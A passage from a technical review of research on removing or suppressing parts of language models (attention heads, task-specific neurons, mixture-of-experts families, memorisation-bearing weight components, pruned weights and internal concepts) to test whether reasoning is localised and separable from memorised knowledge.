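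They don't rule it out either. As described earlier, removing five well-chosen heads together from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B cut its GSM8K score by 40.6%. The remaining heads may compensate when only one is removed, in which case testing heads one at a time would understate what a group contributes.

### Neurons for four kinds of task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader search in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using neurons instead of heads and 46 tasks instead of one. Neuroscientists distinguish several networks in the human brain that support different kinds of thinking, and Han and colleagues sorted their tasks to match: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They note that nobody has checked many of these tasks against human brain activity, so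 the sorting is partly a hypothesis. They tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers:

- Language: "The keys on the table" needs "are", and "The key on the table" needs "is".
- Formal reasoning: "132 - 129 =" gives 3, and "130 - 129 =" gives 1.
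- Physical reasoning: rough charcoal absorbs the light of a flashlight, and a shiny knife blade reflects it.
- Social reasoning: Ali feels joyful after winning a competition, and sad after losing it.

Even the smallest of the six models has about 1.3 million neurons, too many to remove one at a time for every task. Han and colleagues therefore estimated each neuron's importance with a method called attribution patching. They ran both versions of a problem through the model and computed

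$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of neuron i, the number it computes, on each version. The gradient $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ measures how much a small increase in that activation would shift the model towards the original answer and away from the alternative one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "132 - 129 =" and 0.5 on "130 - 129 =", and each extra unit of activation raises the score of "3" relative to "1" by 0.3. Its attribution is then 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. They took these values at the last token before the answer, added them up over all the pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

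A neuron that is equally active on both versions gets a score of zero, however important it is to the model's answer. The method finds neurons that account for the difference between two subtraction problems but can miss neurons that every subtraction requires.

Han and colleagues found that tasks from the same domain shared more of their top neurons than tasks from different domains. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. For two sets of 1,000 neurons, that would be about 229 and 58 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size would share only one or two, so tasks from different domains overlap more than chance would produce. Even tasks from the same domain, however, have mostly different top neurons.

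Overlap alone does not show that the neurons matter, so the researchers also ran ablations. They took the top neurons for one task, the source, and replaced their activations while the model worked on a problem from another task, the target. The replacement values came from an alternative version of the target problem. For example, the source might be addition and the target a short computer program with a loop, which returns 120 with five repetitions and 2 with two. The researchers give the model the five-repetition program but set the addition neurons to the values they would have for the two-repetition version. If the model uses the same neurons for loops as for addition, this should push it towards the wrong answer.

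They did this for all 2,070 combinations of source and target. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All combinations | 25.9 | 2.5 |

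Replacing language neurons harmed language tasks but barely affected reasoning. Replacing neurons from the three reasoning domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points on average. This is a double dissociation between language and reasoning, which none of the layer studies had found. The separation is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two columns is not statistically significant.

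The overall average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to about 19 points.

More seriously, the size of the loss depends on the substitute values. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues' replacement values for the formal-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while mean ablation of the same neurons lowered it by only 8.0 points and zero ablation by 6.2. They explain that these values actively mislead the model because they carry the signal for the other answer. Most of the loss in the table is therefore what Li and Janson call spoofing, not deletion. The model can evidently do most of its formal reasoning without these neurons, though they still look specific to formal reasoning, since mean ablation lowered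 accuracy on tasks in other domains by only 0.6 points.

Physical reasoning is an even clearer case. There the loss fell from 14.9 points under replacement to 1.8 under mean ablation.

### Whether the tasks alone could produce the pattern

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so neurons might group by topic without doing any reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues applied the same analysis to GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on language tasks but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. It scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the reasoning tasks because it mostly gave the same answer to both versions, so one of them had to be wrong.

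In GPT-2, top neurons for tasks in the same domain overlapped 2.7 times as much as those for tasks in different domains. Most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio dropped to 1.6, barely distinguishable from chance. So the texts alone do not produce separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning.

This comparison is less informative than it seems. Attribution patching identifies neurons that push the model towards different answers on the two versions of a problem. GPT-2 hardly distinguishes the two versions, so the method would find little whatever its neurons do. A model that could solve about half of the reasoning problems would make a better test.

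Han and colleagues also tried to recover the four domains from the prompts alone. They grouped the tasks by how similar their sentences were and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The best of four similarity measures scored 0.39, while grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78.

These checks compared the prompts but not the answers, which also differ between domains. Arithmetic answers are numbers, while physical and social problems have answers such as "floats" and "joyful", respectively. The researchers chose the neurons by their effect just before the answer, and most of those neurons lie in middle and late layers. Some of them might therefore only make a certain kind of answer more likely, without helping to work it out. The code tasks count against this explanation, because some of them have words as answers and as a group they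 still share many neurons with arithmetic. The explanation is still a conjecture, which could be tested by using the same answer words in every domain.

In one example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from an identical one kept at room temperature. When they set the model's language neurons to zero, it still correctly explained that the heated band pulls back less strongly and returns less completely to its original length, but its grammar and word forms were faulty. When they set its physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but wrongly claimed that the heated band would return more closely to its original length.

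To make the effect visible in a single answer, they removed the top 5% of neurons, fifty times the share in the main experiment. Removing that many neurons also makes the damage less specific, and one answer only illustrates the effect.

The main experiment used likelihood scoring and short answers, usually without written steps, so the result concerns reasoning the model does internally. The loss could be larger and less specific on a 200-token GSM8K solution, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

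### Experts in Command A+

Mixture-of-experts models look like a promising place to find a separate reasoning component, because the router already divides the work among experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) provides some evidence of specialisation in these models. It found that each neuron in an expert responds to fewer unrelated things (is less polysemantic) than neurons in ordinary feed-forward parts. The difference was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts for each token.

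*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) found that whole groups of experts were much less specialised. It studied Command A+, an open model from Cohere that uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters for each token. The router chooses 8 of 128 experts, and one further expert always runs.

Salomone and colleagues recorded which experts the router chose for different kinds of text. They then formed six families, each containing the 16 experts most characteristic of Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code or general reasoning. They pre-registered the families before removing anything, so that they could not adjust them afterwards to fit the results, and then masked one family at a time.

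A family counted as a module if it met two conditions. Masking it had to harm the model's predictions on its own kind of text more than masking 16 random experts did, by a margin of two standard deviations, and the harm on any other kind of text could be at most a third as large. The main measure of harm was the rise in average negative log-likelihood per token, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. This was computed on Wikipedia articles for the languages and on correct solutions for the three capabilities. A rise of 1.80 means the typical probability fell to about a sixth of what it was.

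| Family | Rise on its own text | Random control | Largest rise elsewhere | Point estimates | With error margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | passes | passes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | passes by 0.002 | fails |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fails | fails |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | passes | fails |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fails by 0.009 | fails |
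| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | fails | fails |

Only Arabic passed both versions of the test. Mathematics passed on the point estimates, because the harm to general reasoning (0.08) was less than a third of the harm to mathematics (0.37). It failed the stricter version, which accounts for uncertainty by comparing the highest plausible harm to general reasoning with a third of the lowest plausible harm to mathematics. That third was 0.11, and the highest plausible harm to general reasoning was above it.

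Salomone and colleagues conclude that one of the six families is a robust module. But their pre-registered analysis, which used point estimates, gives three, including mathematics. They disclose this and note that tiny changes in the numbers would alter the count.

The result for mathematics changed when Salomone and colleagues graded the model on its answers. Masking the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 0.16 on problems from MATH-500 and by 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The second loss is about two-thirds of the first, so by this measure the mathematics experts also serve general reasoning. Salomone and colleagues suggest that solving a problem uses machinery that both kinds of question share, whereas predicting a short answer does not.

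This may well be right, but the tests were small. They used 25 problems from MATH-500 and 80 from MMLU-Pro, so the losses amount to four problems on the first and about nine on the second. MMLU-Pro also contains a good deal of mathematics, so a model that got worse only at mathematics would still lose points on it.

The code family of experts showed the opposite discrepancy. Masking it did not change accuracy on 60 programming tasks, but it raised the negative log-likelihood of the text of those tasks by 1.29 and of mathematics problems by 0.62. These experts clearly process code, but it is uncertain whether the model needs them to write working programs, because a test of 60 tasks could easily miss a small loss in accuracy.

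Arabic passed every test that applied to it. Salomone and colleagues suggest that the router can easily recognise a language with its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and code are computations that share parts. Spanish fits this explanation less well, because it is also a language but passed on one set of texts and only narrowly on another. They also repeated the removals on a full-precision version of the model to check whether compression had blurred the experts' roles. Again, only Arabic passed the stricter test.

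To check whether their method could have found a mathematics module if one existed, the researchers also analysed Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model. By their account, *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) had found separate sets of experts for languages and for tasks in this model. The researchers recovered this structure. The most-used experts for two languages had an overlap of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+ the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40, which shows that its routing is less divided. But these figures measure only which experts the router chooses, not the effect of masking them, so they don't show that the masking test would detect a reasoning module.

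The way the families are defined across layers may also be a problem. Salomone and colleagues describe each family as 16 expert numbers out of 128 and mask them at every layer. The numbering is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next. If they masked the same 16 numbers in every layer, each family would have included many experts with little relation to its subject. A real mathematics module whose experts had different numbers in different layers would then have looked less distinct than it was.

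### A logic module built in by training

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning component into a model instead of searching for one. They started from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, which have about a billion parameters each, and made four copies of every layer, including its attention part. A router sends each token to one of the copies. The copies were meant to become experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, again based on networks in the brain.

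AlKhamissi and colleagues trained the model in three stages. They first collected 3,055 problems with worked solutions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign each sentence of a solution to one of the four experts. Each expert learned only from the sentences assigned to it. Next, they froze the experts and trained the router on the same solutions. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples. Nothing in this last stage forced the experts to remain specialised, but the router's choices stayed much the same.

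Removing the logic expert substantially lowered scores on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved both. Removing whichever expert seemed least relevant to a benchmark raised GSM8K accuracy from 34.7% to 39.0% in the Llama version and from 45.5% to 47.6% in the OLMo version, so an expert that doesn't help with mathematics can apparently make a model worse at it.

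Removing the language expert reduced most scores to about the level of guessing. Scores on MATH fell less, because it consists largely of formulas and the router sends most of its tokens to the logic expert. The removal harmed reasoning far more than replacing language neurons did in Han and colleagues' results, where reasoning hardly changed, but the two removals are not comparable. Han and colleagues replaced one neuron in a thousand, while removing the language expert disrupts the processing of nearly every sentence, because the router sends most tokens to that expert in the early layers.

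The experts' roles were harder to separate on broader tests. Removing the world expert also harmed the social tasks in BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* repeated the removals on a 3-billion-parameter model and again found large losses in mathematics without the logic expert. Some groups of tasks in MMLU and BBH still depended on several experts.

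GSM8K is better evidence here than MATH, because the intact models solve only about 5% of the MATH problems, so removing an expert can lower that score only slightly. But the contrast between the logic and social experts is partly due to routing. On mathematics, the router sends many tokens to the logic expert and few to the social one, so removing the logic expert diverts far more of the computation, even though the two experts are the same size. A control that diverted an equal number of tokens from randomly chosen experts would show how much of the loss is specific to logic. The logic expert's training problems also included 100 from GSM8K, so it had some exposure to that kind of question.

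Even so, the experiment shows that a model can hold much of its mathematical ability in one removable part without becoming much worse overall. A Llama-3.2-1B with the same training but no experts scored 35.7% on GSM8K, about one percentage point more than the divided model.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked their experts with localizers, tests that neuroscientists use to find a brain network in an individual person. A language localizer compares activity on sentences with activity on strings of made-up words, and picks out the units that respond more to the sentences. In the divided model, most of these units were in the language expert. A similar localizer for demanding tasks picked out mostly units in the logic expert. One for social reasoning failed to find the social expert, perhaps because it used only 10 pairs of examples.

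The method came from an earlier study by AlKhamissi and other colleagues, *The LLM Language Network*, which looked for such units in ordinary models. Removing the units identified by the language localizer significantly impaired the models on linguistic tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Han and colleagues describe the study's results for reasoning as mixed. Parts that serve grammar generally seem easier to isolate. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), removing key neurons from Llama-3 changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases for verbs and 59.2% for adjectives, compared with 4.5% and 4.1% when random neurons were removed.

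### Why the results differ

Han and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Salomone and colleagues about whether reasoning is separable, partly because the two groups differ on what counts as a single ability. Salomone and colleagues treat mathematics and code as separate, so when masking the code family also harms mathematics, they take this as evidence that the family is not specific to code. Han and colleagues put both under formal reasoning and would count the same result as evidence for a module. Both groups agree that mathematics and code share parts, which fits the earlier finding that deleting layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B harms both calculation and bracket matching.

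The share of the model removed matters at least as much. Han and colleagues repeated their replacements on Qwen2.5-32B with different numbers of neurons, giving each domain equal weight. With the top 0.05% of neurons, accuracy fell by 15.0 points within the domain and 1.2 elsewhere. With 1%, it fell by 29.0 and 6.2 points, and with 5%, by 43.0 and 16.6. At 5%, the harm elsewhere is 39% of the harm within the domain, which would exceed the one-third limit that Salomone and colleagues set for the worst-affected kind of text, even though 16.6 is only an average.

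A family of 16 experts is 12.5% of a layer's experts. If Command A+ behaves like Qwen2.5-32B, removing that large a share should blur any boundary between abilities. The comparison is rough because experts and neurons are different units and Command A+ uses only 8 experts per token. But the contrast between "modular" and "not modular" could largely disappear if both groups removed equally small parts.

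Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, while Salomone and colleagues selected experts by how often the router used them. Use was a poor guide to importance. Masking up to 32 of the experts that Command A+ uses most widely across subjects lowered its MMLU-Pro score by only about 0.11. Localizers also select units by how active they are, which may be why they worked less well for reasoning than attribution patching did. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, activity and function coincide because the researchers trained the model that way.

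Studies also differ in what replaces the removed part. When an expert is masked, its tokens go to other experts, which may do the job nearly as well. Han and colleagues inserted values that favour the wrong answer, and their losses on formal reasoning shrank to about a quarter when they used averages instead. The choice of replacement alone may explain some of the apparent difference between a dense model with clear modules and a sparse one without them.

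Mixture-of-experts models may also really be organised differently from dense ones. Their training usually includes pressure to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which could scatter the parts that do mathematics across many experts while each neuron remains specialised. That would reconcile Herbst and colleagues' result on neurons with the Command A+ result on families of experts. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies applied the same selection, kind of ablation and threshold to both a dense model and a sparse one. Attribution patching on the neurons inside Command A+'s experts would test it directly.

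## Removing the weights that hold memorised text

The experiments so far removed the parts of a model that do the reasoning. The reverse experiment is to delete the weights that hold memorised training text and test whether the model can still reason. If a model reasoned only by reassembling memorised passages, deleting them should also remove its ability to reason.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues ran this experiment at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and reported it in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They used OLMo-2-7B, a model whose training text is public, so they could check whether a continuation was copied from that text.

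### Finding the weights by curvature

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. After training has lowered the loss, a small change to the weights usually raises it. If a change of size ε in some direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\varepsilon^2$, then κ is the curvature in that direction.

A single memorised passage has high curvature in some directions, because the model can recite it only if certain weights have almost exactly the right values. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over a large sample of text, which gives these directions a low average because few other passages depend on them. Suppose one direction matters to a single passage in 1,000, with κ = 50, and another matters to every passage, with κ = 2. The average curvature is 0.05 in the first direction and 2 in the second. Deleting the directions with low average curvature should therefore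 remove memorised passages and keep the mechanisms that the model uses for all texts.

Nobody can compute the exact curvature for billions of weights, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, they recorded the vectors a that enter it and the gradients g of the loss at its output, over about 20 million tokens, and formed two matrices:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

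Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of G, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These vectors split W into components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

The approximate curvature of each component is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. With λ = (3, 1) and μ = (2, 1), the four curvatures are 6, 3, 2 and 1, which total 12. A threshold of 60% requires 7.2, so the edit keeps only the first two components, which total 9.

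In OLMo-2-7B, the researchers applied a 60% threshold to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, and left the attention weights unchanged.

### What the model lost

To test recitation, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The intact model did so 99.9% of the time and the edited model 3.4%, a loss of 97%. However, the researchers had used other passages from the same corpus to choose which layers to edit. Famous quotations played no part in that choice, and the edited model still completed 16.1% of them word for word, a loss of 84%. Shifting the position of the prompt also recovered some of the training text, raising the average exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

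Other abilities suffered much less, and unequally.

| Ability | Share of original score kept | Example, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True/false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5% to 44.7% |
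| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

The claim that logical reasoning survived is roughly right, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The intact model was already close to guessing on some of the logic tests in BBH, so its scores on them could not fall much. It scored 54% on spotting formal fallacies, where guessing earns 50%, and 34.8% on tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing earns 33%. The gain on true/false expressions is 12 questions out of 250. In the worked example of that gain, the edited model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Like the intact model, it wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, but it then happens to combine the pieces differently.

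Arithmetic clearly got worse. In one GSM8K problem, about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the intact one, including the final sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. Deleting a critical layer produces the same kind of error. Performance also fell on BBH tasks that merely involve numbers. Accuracy at counting the objects in a list fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, while the computer science questions in MMLU-Pro were unaffected.

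Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised individual sums, or exact calculation may depend on directions that the model uses for few other texts. They found that arithmetic problems activate the low-curvature components relatively strongly, as memorised passages do, but those components could be either storing answers or carrying out a calculation.

Factual recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the intact model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

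There was no random control, but a comparison with Balanced Subnet, an earlier method for making models forget, partly makes up for this. The two edits did similar damage to general text prediction, yet Balanced Subnet left the GSM8K score at 61.0%, so the amount of damage doesn't explain the loss of arithmetic. However, Balanced Subnet also left 60% of the famous quotations intact, which means it removed much less memorised text. It may be impossible to remove as much memorised text as the other edit did without harming arithmetic.

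### Why a removal can improve the answers

The curvature edit improved an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier with random labels on a tenth of its images, which it could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the share of those images given their random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

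Language models had shown a similar effect two years earlier. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, decomposed weight matrices by singular values:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

LASER keeps only the components of a weight matrix with the largest singular values $\sigma_i$. It therefore ranks components by their size within the matrix rather than by curvature, which measures how much the loss depends on them. Truncating early feed-forward matrices hurt performance, but truncating late ones often improved it, even with more than 90% of the components removed. On CounterFact, a test of factual knowledge, truncating a single matrix of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%.

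The paper's title is about better reasoning, but most of the paper's tests concern facts or the classification of short texts. On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, truncation changed GPT-J's score from 19.6% to 19.5% and Llama-2-7B's from 16.5% to 17.2%. The largest gain on a logic test, from 44.8% to 63.4% for Llama-2-7B, came on a task with two possible answers, where the intact model had done worse than guessing. Sharma and colleagues searched for the best matrix and degree of truncation separately for each task. They measured the gains on questions kept out of that search, so the gains are real, but no single truncated model was better at every task.

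Before the components were deleted, GPT-J had often answered with a word like "the" or "of" on questions that it got right afterwards. When Sharma and colleagues ran the model on the deleted components alone, it produced either such common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the large and small components push the model towards conflicting answers, and that it produces a common word as a result.

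Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, traced this conflict to a division of labour. Feed-forward layers learn which words commonly follow which, while attention retrieves the answer that fits the context. Given "Madrid is located in", the small model Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 49.9% to "the" and 7.9% to "Spain". After truncation, the probability of "the" fell to 2.7% and that of "Spain" rose to 30.0%.

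The effect also appeared in a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences. In these sequences, a trigger token was followed half the time by the right token, which the model could infer from earlier in the sequence, and half the time by a fixed filler token. The trained model predicted the filler with a probability of about 0.5. Without its second feed-forward part, it predicted the right token with a probability of about 0.98. A mathematical analysis of a simpler, one-layer model gives a reason. In the first step of training, the feed-forward part can learn the filler from a modest number of examples, while attention needs a number roughly proportional to the size of the vocabulary. By the time attention has enough examples, the feed-forward weights already store the filler, so attention can specialise in the context.

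The Madrid example is less of a failure than it looks. If allowed to continue, the intact Pythia-1B writes that Madrid is located in "the north of Spain", which gets the region wrong but names the country. Chen and colleagues point out that the intact model also answers "Spain" when the prompt is "Madrid is located in the country of". So truncation partly changes the form of the answer, and a test that grades only the first word counts that change as knowledge.

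Their results on GSM8K support this reading. With one worked example in the prompt, truncation raised the score of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 56.0% to 66.1%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With eight examples, the usual number, it lowered Phi-3's score from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama's from 56.0% to 53.8%. Truncation seems to help mainly when the prompt gives the model little guidance, and these results are little evidence that the intact model's reasoning was being held back.

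The two kinds of edit also had opposite effects on rare facts. LASER helped most with facts that were rare in GPT-J's training text, while the curvature edit did most harm to rare facts in OLMo-2. The edits' different aims may be enough to explain this. Sharma and colleagues chose the truncation that gave the most correct answers, while Merullo and colleagues chose the edit that best suppressed recitation. Merullo and colleagues also tried truncation by singular values, tuned to suppress recitation, and it removed nearly as much memorised text as the curvature edit. What a truncation removes evidently depends on which matrices it cuts and how much of each it removes.

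### Removing weights all over the network

Engineers often shrink a model by setting individual weights to zero throughout the network. The share of weights they remove is called the sparsity. Methods such as SparseGPT and Wanda run sample text through the model and look for the weights whose removal changes each layer's output least.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, measured how much sparsity different abilities could withstand. They pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the original:

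- Answering questions from memory: 30% on TriviaQA and 40% on a second set.
- Answering with the evidence in the prompt: 50% to 60%.
- Answering from evidence that contradicts what the model learned in training: 70%.
- Working out a classification rule from 32 labelled examples in the prompt: 60% to 70%, depending on the rule.

Recall of facts therefore failed well before the ability to use information in the prompt did. Jin and colleagues found the same order without pruning, when they compared smaller and larger models of one family. They conjecture that each additional fact needs more weights, whereas one small mechanism for learning from examples can serve any task.

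They also pruned the attention and feed-forward weights of LLaMA-13B separately. The feed-forward weights mattered more for recall, as Chen and colleagues' account would predict. The two mattered about equally for learning from examples, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that they have clearly separate functions.

None of these tests requires a long chain of reasoning. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) used tests that do. They pruned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, which the model had to recall from memory. FOLIO tests logic, and Temporal Sequences tests whether the model can work out from a person's schedule when they could have done something. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

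| Sparsity | MuSiQue | AIME24 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning. That holds for the easier logic tests, but scores on competition mathematics collapsed only one step after scores on MuSiQue. Each score comes from a single run, and MuSiQue is an awkward measure of knowledge because a model can recall the facts and still fail to connect them. They also tested a Qwen model, but it answered only 1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly before pruning, so its results can't confirm that knowledge fails before reasoning.

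When whole layers were removed, the order looked different, with written mathematics failing first and recall of trivia declining only moderately. *UniComp* (2026) compared both methods on the same tests and found that reasoning suffered more than knowledge under both, by a similar margin. Scattered pruning with Wanda left Llama-3.1-8B with 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score, while a version with whole layers removed, followed by retraining, kept 92% and 47%. These results cast doubt on the idea that scattered pruning erases facts while layer removal breaks reasoning.

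The likely reason is that *UniComp* measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which a pruned model may answer correctly even when it could no longer supply the same facts for TriviaQA. If so, much of the apparent disagreement about which ability fails first comes from differences between the tests.

Which ability appears more fragile can also depend on how much is removed. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reduced the number of experts that run for each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B below the usual eight. With six, the model kept 97.5% of its knowledge score, slightly less than it kept in mathematics and code. With two, it kept 60.4% of its knowledge score but only 13.5% in mathematics and code.

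*A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) tested small networks built to solve puzzles and found an extreme case of small errors spoiling a whole solution. After 25% pruning, one network still filled in 86.4% of maze cells correctly but solved none of the mazes, whereas it had solved 86.8% of them before. Some failures in language models are different. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that pruned reasoning models often never finish their answers, but that the answers they do finish are mostly still correct.

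The pruning method itself can also worsen the loss of reasoning ability. If the sample text consists only of prompts, the method can remove weights that the model needs when writing out a solution. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) added the model's own written reasoning to the sample, and the pruned models lost substantially less accuracy in mathematics and code.

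## Suppressing the concepts a model reasons with internally

Pruning and truncation change a model's weights, so they affect everything the model does afterwards. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) removed individual concepts from the residual stream while the model was running, without changing its weights. They work at Anthropic and mainly used its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

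A model can take reasoning steps without writing them down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers call a question like this a two-hop question.

### The Jacobian lens

Before removing "spider" from the stream, a researcher has to find it there. Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later on. They used the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of the stream at layer ℓ on each number of the stream at the last layer, and averaged it over many cases:

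$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and $h_L(t')$ is the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts resembling training data. In a single prompt, the Jacobian also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. Averaging is meant to leave only the model's general tendency to put the concept into words.

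The Jacobian lens replaces all the layers after ℓ with this one matrix and then finishes in the usual way:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the top few words describe what the stream contains at that point.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the stream that belongs to one token, called its lens vector. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, the row of $W_U$ for "spider" is (1, 0), and

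$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lens vector for "spider" is then (0.5, 2), and a stream of (1, 3) scores 6.5 for "spider" before rescaling. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and would give a score of only 1. It assumes that every layer represents a word the same way the last layer does, which is a poor assumption early in the network.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so the lens vectors together could describe any stream. But only a few of them are strongly active at a time, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything that a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can add up to. This part of the stream never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. It held meaningful content only from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before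 the end, where the lens mostly shows the next output word.

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept that takes two or more tokens to write has no vector of its own. Removing the J-space may leave such concepts in place, and any ability that survives the removal may still depend on them.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

When Sonnet 4.5 processes the question about webs, "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". They put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V, computed the amount of each in the stream as $c = V^\dagger h$ (where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of V), and swapped the two amounts:

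$$h \rightarrow h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The function σ swaps the two entries of c, and the formula leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

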